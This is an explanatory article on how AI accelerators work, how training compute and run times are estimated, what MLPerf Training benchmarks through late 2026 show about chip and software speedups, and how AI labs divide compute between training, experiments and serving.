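# AI chips, faster model feedback and the growth of spending on training infrastructure

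## What an accelerator does, and how a model gets feedback

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The two main kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for drawing images, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), designed by Google. Most developers now train their AI models on Nvidia's GPUs. The number and speed of the accelerators a developer can get affect how soon it finds out whether a new model works and how much it has to spend on training. For a smaller developer, they can determine whether training a new model is worth trying at all.

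### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a large table of weights (also called parameters), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplying and adding together are called matrix multiplication. The weights hold what the network has learned. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI published in 2020, has about 175 billion of them.

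Training is the search for good weights. The computer takes a batch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and runs it forward through the layers to predict each next token. It compares the predictions with the real text and works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts all the weights a little and repeats the process with the next batch. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), the great majority of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each multiplication on the way forward requires two of the same size on the way back.

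This gives a simple rule for estimating the compute a training run needs. Running the model forward takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, and running it backward takes twice that, so the total is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, multiplied six by 174.6 billion weights and 300 billion tokens and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The count leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied the same rule to its own models. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every weight on every token. Sparse models need far less compute for their size. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and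 colleagues (2021) put Google's GShard-600B at 1.33 × 10²² FLOP, because it uses only 0.25% of its 619 billion weights per token.

### How GPUs and TPUs speed it up

A matrix multiplication repeats the same multiply-and-add billions of times, with very little branching. Most of these operations are independent, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can do many of them at once.

A modern Nvidia GPU multiplies matrices with tensor cores, small circuits that each multiply two small blocks of numbers at once. Course notes from the University of Washington give the example of the A100, which has 432 tensor cores. Each core does 512 operations per clock cycle, and the chip runs 1.41 billion cycles a second, so together the cores do 312 trillion operations a second. GPUs also contain hardware for other kinds of work, which makes them more general-purpose than TPUs. That hardly matters for large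 language models, and the lecture slides *Scaling on GPUs* treat the GPU as little more than a matrix multiplier.

A TPU takes the same approach further. Its core is a grid of cells called a systolic array. The weights sit in the cells and the data flows in from the left. Each cell multiplies its weight by the incoming data, adds the result to a running total from the cell above, and passes the new total down. Reading from memory takes much more power than arithmetic, and this arrangement needs fewer reads because a number, once fetched, travels through many cells.

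Researchers adopted GPUs before other accelerators. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two GPUs, and its results persuaded much of the field to use GPUs too. Krizhevsky had to write the GPU code himself, according to *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind. Within a couple of years, researchers could use software libraries instead.

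Google built its own chip because it projected in 2013 that its data centers would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting chip, the TPU, which has a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add cells. Google designed, built and deployed it in 15 months and had it running by 2015. It ran finished models about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPU and CPU (ordinary processor) of its day, but it could not replace GPUs in training, so Google kept buying them. Later TPUs can both train and run models.

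### Three limits on a system

The speed on a manufacturer's data sheet is a peak. Whether a system gets near it depends on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how many bytes a second the chip can load from its own memory) and the links between chips.

Nvidia's H100 GPU can do about 989 trillion operations a second but load only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so part of it sits idle unless it does roughly 295 operations on each byte it loads. Matrix multiplication can reach that ratio because the chip loads a weight once and uses it for a whole batch. *How to Scale Your Model*'s chapter *All About Rooflines* puts the threshold for a GPU at close to 300 tokens per batch for each copy of the model, and training batches are usually larger than that. Multiplying two lists of numbers together takes only half an operation per byte.

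Even a small amount of non-matrix arithmetic can take up much of a chip's running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) measured one layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and found that matrix operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of the arithmetic took 39% of the time, mostly because of data movement. On those figures, a chip with infinitely fast matrix operations would have sped up that layer by a factor of at most about 2.6.

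A large model does not fit on one chip, so it is split across several, which exchange partial results over links. In Google's TPU v5p, a link to a neighboring chip carries about 100 billion bytes a second, 25 times less than the 2.5 trillion that memory delivers, according to the chapter *How to Think About TPUs* in *How to Scale Your Model*. TPUs connect only to their nearest four or six neighbors, which is cheap to wire and lets Google join up to 8,960 v5p chips in one network. Nvidia's design costs more, but it connects up to 256 H100s so that each can reach any other directly. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) predicts that link speed and coordination will become the dominant constraints as models spread over more chips.

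Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory or link bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that peak compute rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which held the number format fixed, found slower growth but a similar gap, with speed doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. In September 2026, *Co-Fabric* (2026) still described accelerators that can rarely sustain their peak speed because they wait for data. Engineers call this the memory wall. Because of it, a chip with eight times the peak speed seldom does eight times the work unless somebody also rewrites the software.

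### How long a training run takes

All of this fits into one formula:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)**

The last term accounts for the memory wall and the slow links. Epoch AI puts it at roughly 20% to 70% for training. Patterson and colleagues measured between 28% and 39% for four Google models on the third-generation TPU, so 35% is a fair assumption for an example.

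Published peak speeds for the same chip can differ. NVIDIA lists its V100, the GPU on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, at 125 trillion operations a second in the version with fast links and 112 trillion in the version without. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017) gave 120 trillion for the faster version. NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion, but the chip can reach that speed only when a fixed pattern of the weights is zero and it can skip them. The usable figure is half as large, and anyone who puts the larger one into the formula will get half the correct training time.

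| System | Peak per chip (trillion operations a second) | Share of peak | Time for 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 V100s | 125 | 35%, assumed | about 83 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 989 | 35%, assumed | about 10.5 days |
| 10,000 H100s, perfect scaling | 989 | 35%, assumed | about 1 day |
| 10,000 V100s, as OpenAI ran GPT-3 | 125 | 20%, measured | 14.8 days |

The one-day figure holds only if ten times the chips do ten times the work, and real systems lose some of that speedup to communication. In the last row, at 35% of peak, GPT-3 would have taken a little over eight days on the same 10,000 chips. Reaching that share through better software or faster links would have saved more than six days without buying more GPUs.

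The H100 rows are probably slightly too favorable to the newer chip. From the V100 to the H100, peak speed rose about eightfold but memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold, which makes 35% of peak harder to reach.

### Four feedback loops

A feedback loop is the cycle of changing a model, observing the result and deciding on the next change. Model development has at least four such loops, and a faster chip helps some much more than others.

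**The training step** is the shortest feedback loop. If each batch holds a million tokens, one step for a model of GPT-3's size takes about 24 seconds on 1,000 V100s and three seconds on 1,000 H100s, using the formula above. No person takes part, since the error is used directly to adjust the weights. Faster chips shorten this loop almost in proportion, until memory or links hold them back. But the error measures only how well the model predicts the next token. An engineer can see from a falling error curve that the run is healthy, but can learn very little from it about whether anyone will find the finished model useful.

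An experiment takes hours to weeks. A developer changes the design or the data, trains a trial model and compares test scores. A large model can take a month to train, so researchers mostly try their ideas on small versions. Google's automated search for a better network design, which produced the Evolved Transformer, tested candidates on a small stand-in task and took 6.8 days on 200 TPUs. Outside researchers who assumed full-size trials overestimated the energy an average organization would use for this search by a factor of 18.7.

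Faster chips can change how people work. Nvidia's 2017 data sheet shows one training job falling from 44 hours on eight K80 GPUs to 7.4 hours on eight V100s, so a result that took nearly two days could arrive the same day. Nvidia chose the job and published the figures itself, but the V100s were clearly faster. Faster chips don't speed up the thinking between runs, when somebody has to come up with the next idea and judge whether a small gain in a score is real. A result from a small model may also not hold for a larger one. *How to Scale Your Model* says that promising designs routinely fail because they can't run efficiently at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them efficient.

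**Users' responses** to a deployed checkpoint, a saved version of the model, take hours to months to collect. Chips run the model for users, which is called serving or inference, and retrain it on their responses, in some products through reinforcement learning on user behavior. Chips can generate replies very quickly. For a model with 200 billion weights on 32 fourth-generation TPUs, the time to load all the weights sets a minimum of about 10 milliseconds per token. But faster chips don't make users respond sooner. A developer who wants to know whether users come back after a month has to wait a month, and a product with few users may need weeks to collect enough responses to learn from.

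**A new model generation** takes months. It starts with pre-training, a long stage of learning from large datasets, which is what the table above measures. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior and skills, using worked examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, gets a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. RL needs more arithmetic per token than pre-training because the model has to generate the attempt before it can learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts eight operations per weight per token for RL, or ten if the method also runs a reference copy of the model, compared with six for pre-training. Generating text also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast this stage will go.

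Faster chips shorten both stages. They do much less to speed up collecting and cleaning data, writing examples and grading answers by hand, testing for safety, and deciding whether to release the model. If pre-training takes three of a generation's nine months, a chip that is eight times faster cuts the total to a little over six months.

Pre-training, post-training, experiments and serving all draw on the same stock of chips, so a GPU that is serving users isn't available for experiments. If the sellers' own estimates are right, serving took the largest share even before chatbots became popular. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that serving made up 80% to 90% of demand.

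Near-real-time feedback means that a change to a model produces a result that can guide the next change within hours instead of weeks. Training steps are far quicker, but people don't base decisions on them. Experiments on small models can provide feedback this quickly, and so can products with enough users who react quickly. A new generation of a large model takes far longer.

### A shorter run or a bigger model

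A developer with faster chips can train a larger model instead of finishing sooner. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as its size, its training text and its compute grow, so developers can use small runs to forecast the result of a large one. These relationships are called scaling laws. They made it possible to budget for compute, because a company could estimate beforehand how much a given amount of money would lower the error. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) then estimated how best to divide each compute budget between model size and training text. By one of its methods, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP should train a model of one billion weights on 20 billion tokens, and a run about 110 times larger should train ten billion weights on about 220 billion tokens. A model ten times the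 size thus needs roughly a hundred times the compute. GPT-3 looks badly undertrained by this standard. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, but by this method a model of its size should get 4.3 trillion tokens and about 14 times the compute that OpenAI used.

A developer that replaces 1,000 V100s with 1,000 H100s can train the same model in 10.5 days instead of 83, which gives it time for eight attempts where it used to have one. Or it can keep training for 83 days and use eight times the compute on a model two and a half to three times as large. It can then expect a lower error, but it waits as long for the result as it did before.

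## How much faster the same model trains in timed benchmarks

The estimate of 10.5 days for GPT-3 on 1,000 H100s assumes that the chips reach 35% of their peak speed. Timed benchmarks don't need this assumption, because engineers measure how long different machines take to train the same model to the same quality.

### ImageNet, from six days to two minutes

The first timed benchmarks of this kind used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Its standard training set has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. In 2012, AlexNet took five to six days to train on this set using two GPUs.

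By 2017 most researchers timed ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet. ResNet-50 is deeper, needs about five times as much arithmetic per image, and gets about 76% of test images right on its first guess, against roughly 60% for AlexNet. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained it in one hour on 256 Nvidia P100 GPUs. Training took 29 hours on eight of the same GPUs, so 32 times the chips gave 29 times the speed. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, cut the time to 15 minutes in November 2017 with 1,024 P100s. In July 2018 a team from Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University reached 6.6 minutes, and that November Google reported 2.2 minutes on 1,024 third-generation TPUs.

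These records slightly overstate the progress because some teams stopped at a lower accuracy, Preferred Networks at 74.9% and Tencent at 75.8%. Facebook and Google both reached about 76.3%, so their results are the fairest to compare. Google was 27 times faster than Facebook with four times as many chips. The remaining factor of nearly seven came from faster chips and better software.

All of these teams used very large batches. If 256 GPUs each process 32 images, the batch holds 8,192, and the network adjusts its weights only once for all of them. With far fewer adjustments in each pass through the data, each one has to be bigger. Goyal and colleagues increased the size of the adjustments in proportion to the batch, phasing in the increase over the first few passes. Accuracy held steady for batches of up to 8,192 images and fell for larger ones. Today's largest clusters face a similar problem.

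### How MLPerf Training works

The industry consortium MLCommons has run the MLPerf Training benchmark since 2018. The benchmark measures the wall-clock time a system needs to train a given model on a given dataset to a preset quality target, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. ResNet-50 was in the suite until version 4.1, with a target of 75.90% accuracy.

MLPerf Training has a closed and an open division. The closed division is for comparing machines, so everybody has to train the same model. An older edition of the rules, in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, also requires the same optimizer, the procedure that uses the model's errors to adjust its weights. The open division lets submitters change the model or the method. MLCommons also separates systems that customers can already buy or rent from previews and experimental hardware.

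Training starts from random choices, so the same machine takes a different time on each run. Submitters repeat the benchmark a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons puts the remaining variation at very roughly 5% either way for most tests, so a 3% gap between two systems could be due to chance.

The submitters are mostly chipmakers, cloud companies and server makers. The June 2026 round (v6.0) included 95 different systems with 13 kinds of accelerator (MLCommons, 2026), but in the November round (v6.1), 80% of the closed-division entries ran on Nvidia hardware, by Nvidia's own count (NVIDIA, 2026). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on the company's blog, lists Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Dell and the University of Florida among those that used its chips. Competitors choose which tests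 to enter, and only Nvidia had results on all seven. AMD, the other large GPU maker, has also been behind on speed. In 2025 its newest GPU only matched Nvidia's previous generation on a popular fine-tuning test, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*.

### The November 2026 round

The largest test in the suite uses DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. The November round also added a reinforcement learning test on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

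In the table, GB200 and GB300 are two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Rubin is the generation after it, and Ironwood is Google's seventh-generation TPU. The times are the ones the submitters announced. Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, published theirs directly. The 1.38 minutes for 10,240 GB300s comes from *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It attributes the figure to Nvidia's technical notes and also lists Google's smaller Ironwood runs. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the minutes.

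| Test | System | Time to target (minutes) | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| | 8,192 Ironwood | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| | 4,096 Ironwood | 2.62 | 10,700 |
| | 2,048 Ironwood | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| | 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| | 256 Rubin (CoreWeave) | 17.65 | 4,500 |
| | 256 GB300 (Google Cloud) | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, RL | 1,024 Rubin | 10.44 | 10,700 |
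| | 640 Ironwood | 18.02 | 11,500 |
| | 256 GB200 (CoreWeave) | 22.78 | 5,800 |

The 10,240 GB300s finished first because there were so many of them, although the Rubin is a faster chip. They used more than three times as much chip time as the 1,024 Rubins.

### What a newer chip adds

With 1,024 GPUs in each system, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.94 times as fast as GB300, its best result. On the other six tests, Nvidia reports gains of 1.4 to 1.6 times per GPU.

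Nvidia advertised a larger gain when it launched Rubin in January 2026, claiming 3.5 times Blackwell's peak training speed, 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and twice the bandwidth on the links between GPUs. The peak figure uses FP4, a format that stores each number in only four bits. The GB300 handles FP4 faster than the first Blackwell chips did. Nvidia gives its FP4 rate as three times its eight-bit rate, compared with two times for the first chips. Rubin's peak advantage over the GB300 is therefore about 2.3 times, which is closer to the gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The memory wall is a likely reason for the rest of the shortfall.

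The measured speedup depends just as much on the choice of baseline. CoreWeave reported that 256 Rubins trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast as 256 GB200s. CoreWeave calculated this ratio itself, and MLCommons has not verified it.

### What more chips add

Engineers measure the benefit of extra chips by scaling efficiency, which is the speedup divided by the factor by which the number of chips increased. If ten times as many chips make training ten times as fast, the efficiency is 100%.

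| Test and chip | Number of chips | Increase in chips | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Rubin | 256 to 1,024 | 4× | about 3.9× | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Ironwood | 2,048 to 4,096 | 2× | 1.9× | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Ironwood | 2,048 to 8,192 | 4× | 3.0× | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,024 to 10,240 | 10× | 5.8× | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Blackwell | 512 to 5,120 | 10× | about 8.5× | 85% |
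| Llama 3.1 8B, GB200 | 72 to 1,024 | 14× | 3.1× | 22% |

The Rubin figure comes from Nvidia and is based on a 256-GPU time of about 16 minutes. Nvidia also lists an unverified 256-GPU run of 14.7 minutes, which would lower the efficiency to 89%, but tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek* warns against mixing the two. The row for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, comes from the November 2025 round, in which Nvidia reported 85%. The last row is the roughest because it compares CoreWeave's time from November 2026 with Nvidia's from June.

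Dave Salvator, a product director at Nvidia, said in Fierce Sensors' *latest mlperf result bolsters nvidia gigawatt ai factories pitch* that engineers are happy with 70%, and at 90% "they are doing happy dances". By that standard 58% is poor, although it still made the wait much shorter.

The faster run used 72% more chip time. That is easier to justify when experiments have to run in sequence, because that is when large clusters speed up feedback most. Suppose a developer has 10,240 GB300s and wants to test ten ideas, each needing a run the size of this benchmark. Running the tests one at a time on all the chips takes about 14 minutes. Splitting the cluster into ten groups of 1,024 and running the tests in parallel takes eight. But if each idea depends on the result of the one before, the tests can't run in parallel, and they take 80 minutes on one group of 1,024, against 14 on the whole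 cluster.

### Communication and the critical batch size

Some of the loss comes from communication. When engineers spread a model over more chips, each chip has less arithmetic to do between exchanges, but the exchanges don't shrink as quickly. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because their experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange tokens and wait for results in every layer. One slow link can delay all the chips. NVIDIA's engineers try to overlap this communication with the arithmetic so that the chips don't sit idle. The extra communication may be why DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, scaled worse than the dense Llama 3.1 405B over the same tenfold increase, although the DeepSeek-V3 comparison also began with twice as many chips.

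If part of the training time shrinks in proportion to the number of chips and the rest stays fixed, the two GB300 times imply a fixed part of about 38 seconds, nearly half of the 83 seconds that 10,240 GPUs took. Two measurements aren't enough to show whether that part is really fixed, or what it consists of.

The other loss would remain even if communication were free. It has to do with how much a larger batch teaches the model.

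For every example in a batch, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which each weight should move. Single examples give noisy gradients, so training averages over the batch. Doubling a small batch makes the average much more reliable, and the model can reach the target in roughly half as many steps. Once the average is already close to the true gradient, doubling the batch again adds very little. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI worked out where the change comes in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018):

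**critical batch size ≈ tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²**

Here G is the true gradient, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. The ratio is the gradient noise scale. At a batch of this size, the noise left in the average is as large as the gradient itself. The number of steps then follows approximately from

**steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

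If a developer starts with a batch one tenth of the critical size, training takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. Ten times as many chips can process a batch ten times as large in the same time, which cuts the steps to twice the minimum. Training is then only 5.5 times as fast, even if communication between chips adds no delay. Another tenfold increase in chips and batch size cuts the steps to 1.1 times the minimum, which speeds up training by only a further factor of 1.8.

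The example's 5.5 is close to the 5.8 that Nvidia measured only because the example starts at one tenth. The published times don't separate the two kinds of loss.

McCandlish and colleagues also found that the critical batch size grows as a model improves. For ImageNet it was around 1,000 images early in training and tens of thousands later. Once a model has learned the obvious patterns, it takes more examples to estimate which changes will improve it further. A long training run may therefore use a huge cluster more efficiently in its later stages than a short benchmark suggests.

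The limit of adding chips is clearest with small models. CoreWeave trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, to its target in 13.70 minutes on 72 GB200s, and Nvidia needed 4.46 minutes with 1,024. Fourteen times the chips made training three times as fast. CoreWeave took 7.16 minutes on 72 Rubins, which was 1.9 times as fast with the same number of chips. For the small trial models that researchers use in most experiments, a faster chip shortens the wait more than a much bigger cluster does. The bigger cluster lets them run more trials at once.

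### The reinforcement learning test

The Qwen3.5 test covers a part of post-training in which the model learns to solve coding tasks. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), generates several attempts at each task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The test ends when the model reaches 69% accuracy on a set of coding tasks.

CoreWeave's 256 GB200s finished the test in 22.78 minutes, and Nvidia's 1,024 Rubins finished it in 10.44. Nvidia used four times as many chips, and each was faster, but the time fell by only slightly more than half. On 64 GPUs, Nvidia measured Rubin at 1.4 times the speed of the GB300 in this test. If its lead over the older GB200 is at least as large, the scaling efficiency between the two entries is at most 39%. This figure is rough because two companies tuned the systems, but the usual 5% variation can't explain a shortfall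 this large.

Chips can sit idle at more points in a reinforcement learning run than in pre-training. They generate attempts one token at a time, the system scores the answers, and long attempts can hold up short ones. In Google's run on 640 Ironwood chips, some chips generated code while others learned from it. Google says the chips doing the learning waited for less than 3% of the run, but that figure excludes the chips generating the code.

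Google's model ended at 76.5% accuracy, well above the 69% target. If the system checked accuracy only at intervals, the model may have reached the target some time before the clock stopped. Infrequent checks can add minutes to a run's recorded time.

A team can try several versions of a post-training recipe in one day when each run takes about 23 minutes on 256 GPUs and scoring is automatic, so the team doesn't have to wait for users to react.

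### What software adds

Each new round combines newer chips with better code, and the cleanest way to separate their effects is to compare results on unchanged hardware. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports that in the November round software alone made AMD's systems about 20% faster and Nvidia's between 20% and 85% faster, depending on the test. The upper end of that range is a larger speedup than moving from GB300 to Rubin gives on most of the tests.

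Nvidia's own training time for DeepSeek-V3 also fell, from 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s in June to 1.38 minutes on 10,240 in November. Speed rose 46% with 25% more chips, so even if the extra chips had scaled perfectly, other improvements would have had to add a further 17%.

Some gains need both new hardware and new engineering work. Nvidia's fastest training time for Llama 3.1 405B improved by a factor of 2.7 between the two benchmark rounds of 2025. In the second round, Nvidia used about twice as many GPUs and switched to FP4 arithmetic. If the extra GPUs scaled perfectly, all the other changes, including FP4, account for a factor of about 1.3. The chips had to support FP4, and engineers had to work out which calculations could use such low-precision numbers without spoiling the result. Nvidia was the only company in that round to submit FP4 results that met the accuracy target.

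The closed division deliberately excludes gains from better models and training methods, since everybody trains the same model in the same way. A public contest that began in 2024 fixes the hardware instead. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had reproduced the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, in 45 minutes on eight H100s. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, then challenged others to reach the same error on the same text faster, using the same eight GPUs but changing anything else they wanted.

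By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, about 15 times faster than Karpathy's run on identical chips. His run used about 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version about 0.7 billion, so nearly all of the gain came from learning more per token. The contestants changed the network's design and wrote a new optimizer, Muon, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI later adapted to train its far larger Kimi K2.

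The fifteenfold speedup is larger than that of any chip generation in the MLPerf tables. But it was measured on a very small model against a baseline that nobody had tuned for speed, and few of these tricks have a track record at large scale. Still, the contest suggests that when a developer reports much faster training, the chips may account for only part of the speedup.

### How little of a real run the clock covers

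MLPerf times training only up to a quality far below that of a finished model. The target for Llama 3.1 405B is a log perplexity of 5.6, which means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 270 equally likely ones. The target in the older GPT-3 test was 2.69, or about 15 tokens. MLCommons has also started its largest tests from a saved checkpoint, so their times leave out the first part of training. The GPT-OSS 20B test, which uses a small open-weight model from OpenAI, starts from random weights, partly so that submitters don't have to download a checkpoint. Even so, it covers only what MLCommons calls a "representative sliver of end-to-end training". A single server with eight GPUs can run this test, which is meant for organizations that can't afford the largest ones.

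Submitters tune their own entries and have every reason to do so. On 256 Rubin GPUs, CoreWeave took 17.65 minutes on the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark and Nvidia took about 16, so a customer without Nvidia's engineers should probably expect slower training than the record. The benchmark times also exclude the weeks of engineering before the run. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) contains submitters' own explanations of their results, with a note that these do not reflect MLCommons' views.

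Training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch would take far longer than the benchmark's 1.38 minutes. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took nearly two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At six operations per active weight per token, pre-training required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The GB300 peaks at about 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so 10,240 of them running at 35% of peak would need roughly two days, more than 2,000 times as long as the benchmark took. This estimate excludes post-training and failed runs.

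## What laboratories' records show about where extra computing power goes

For the past decade, developers of the largest models have mostly used faster machines to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner, and their training runs have become longer. AlexNet took five to six days to train in 2012, GPT-3 about 15 days in 2020, and DeepSeek-V3 nearly two months in 2024. Large runs often last up to 90 days, as Llama 3's did, according to a comment from the research institute Epoch AI on the post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*.

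### How the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Its *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, gives a similar rate of 4.4 times a year for the wider set of notable models since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

The largest known run on Epoch's list is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Training Grok 4 would take more than four and a half years on the 10,000 H100s that could train GPT-3 in about a day, and five and a half months on 100,000 H100s.

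Epoch AI has broken down the growth since 2018, using the ten largest models of their time. The last column applies Epoch's method of comparing the logarithms of the growth rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
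| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

The three factors multiply to only 3.65 because Epoch doesn't know all three for every model. Among the models for which it does, the product of the three grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. Epoch left out a fourth factor, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It has estimates of that share for only 22 models, among which it rose by about 10% a year.

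If models had stayed the same size, faster chips alone would have shortened training runs by 29% a year. Faster chips and more of them together raised the computing power used for a large run by a factor of about 2.4 a year. But the amount of arithmetic in a run grew by a factor of more than four a year, so runs took longer.

Training runs also lengthened in other samples. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5. The Epoch comment on run lengths gives growth of about 30% a year for notable models over a decade. The longest runs therefore lengthened until at least about the middle of 2025. The data on run length appear to end there, so they don't cover the largest runs of 2026.

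These lists leave out a lot of training. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so a training run that a company abandoned doesn't appear. Epoch AI also calls a model notable only if it meets a criterion such as setting a record on a recognized benchmark, having more than 1,000 citations or being widely used.

The samples of the largest models are also biased toward long runs, because Epoch picks them by training compute and a longer run uses more compute. The figure of 1.53 describes record-sized runs and probably overstates how much a typical project has lengthened. The 30% figure for notable models is a better guide to the typical project, although that group also includes only successful projects.

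### Why a longer run can be the better choice

A team that has to finish a model by a fixed date can start now on the chips it has, or wait for better ones and train for less time. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* works through this choice. Its simplest form has a short solution. Suppose the computing power a team can get grows by a factor of eᵍ a year, the deadline is at time T, and the team starts at time s and keeps the same machines until the end. Then

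**compute by the deadline ∝ (T − s) × e^(g × s)**

Starting later makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The product is greatest when T − s = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, g is about 0.87 and the best run lasts about 14 months.

Better training methods shorten the best length for a training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training time needed to match GPT-2's error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. A team that can't change its methods during a run misses these improvements as well as the growth in computing power. Counting both brings the best length down to between six and seven months.

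Both results are rough because some teams can change their machines or software during a run. Epoch expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor choice, and that limit falls between the two results. GPT-3's 15-day run and Llama 3's 90-day run were both much shorter, so developers had good reason to lengthen their runs. Under the formula, runs can't keep getting longer forever, because the faster chips and methods improve, the more a developer loses by committing to today's.

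If the current trend continues, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, so growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster or take them from other work. According to Epoch's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, laboratories might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training runs a larger share of their compute, even if their total stock grows more slowly. That would leave less room for experiments.

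### How OpenAI divides its compute

The final training run is the largest single job for most developers, but it can be a small part of their yearly compute. A run that takes a third of a developer's chips for three months uses a twelfth of the year's capacity. Experiments go on all year, and many test ideas that fail.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, cites an Epoch estimate that roughly a quarter of the 2024 spending, or about $1.7 billion, went to serving users. That leaves about $5 billion for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.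 OpenAI therefore probably spent at least $2.5 billion on research and experiments that year, more than it spent on serving users.

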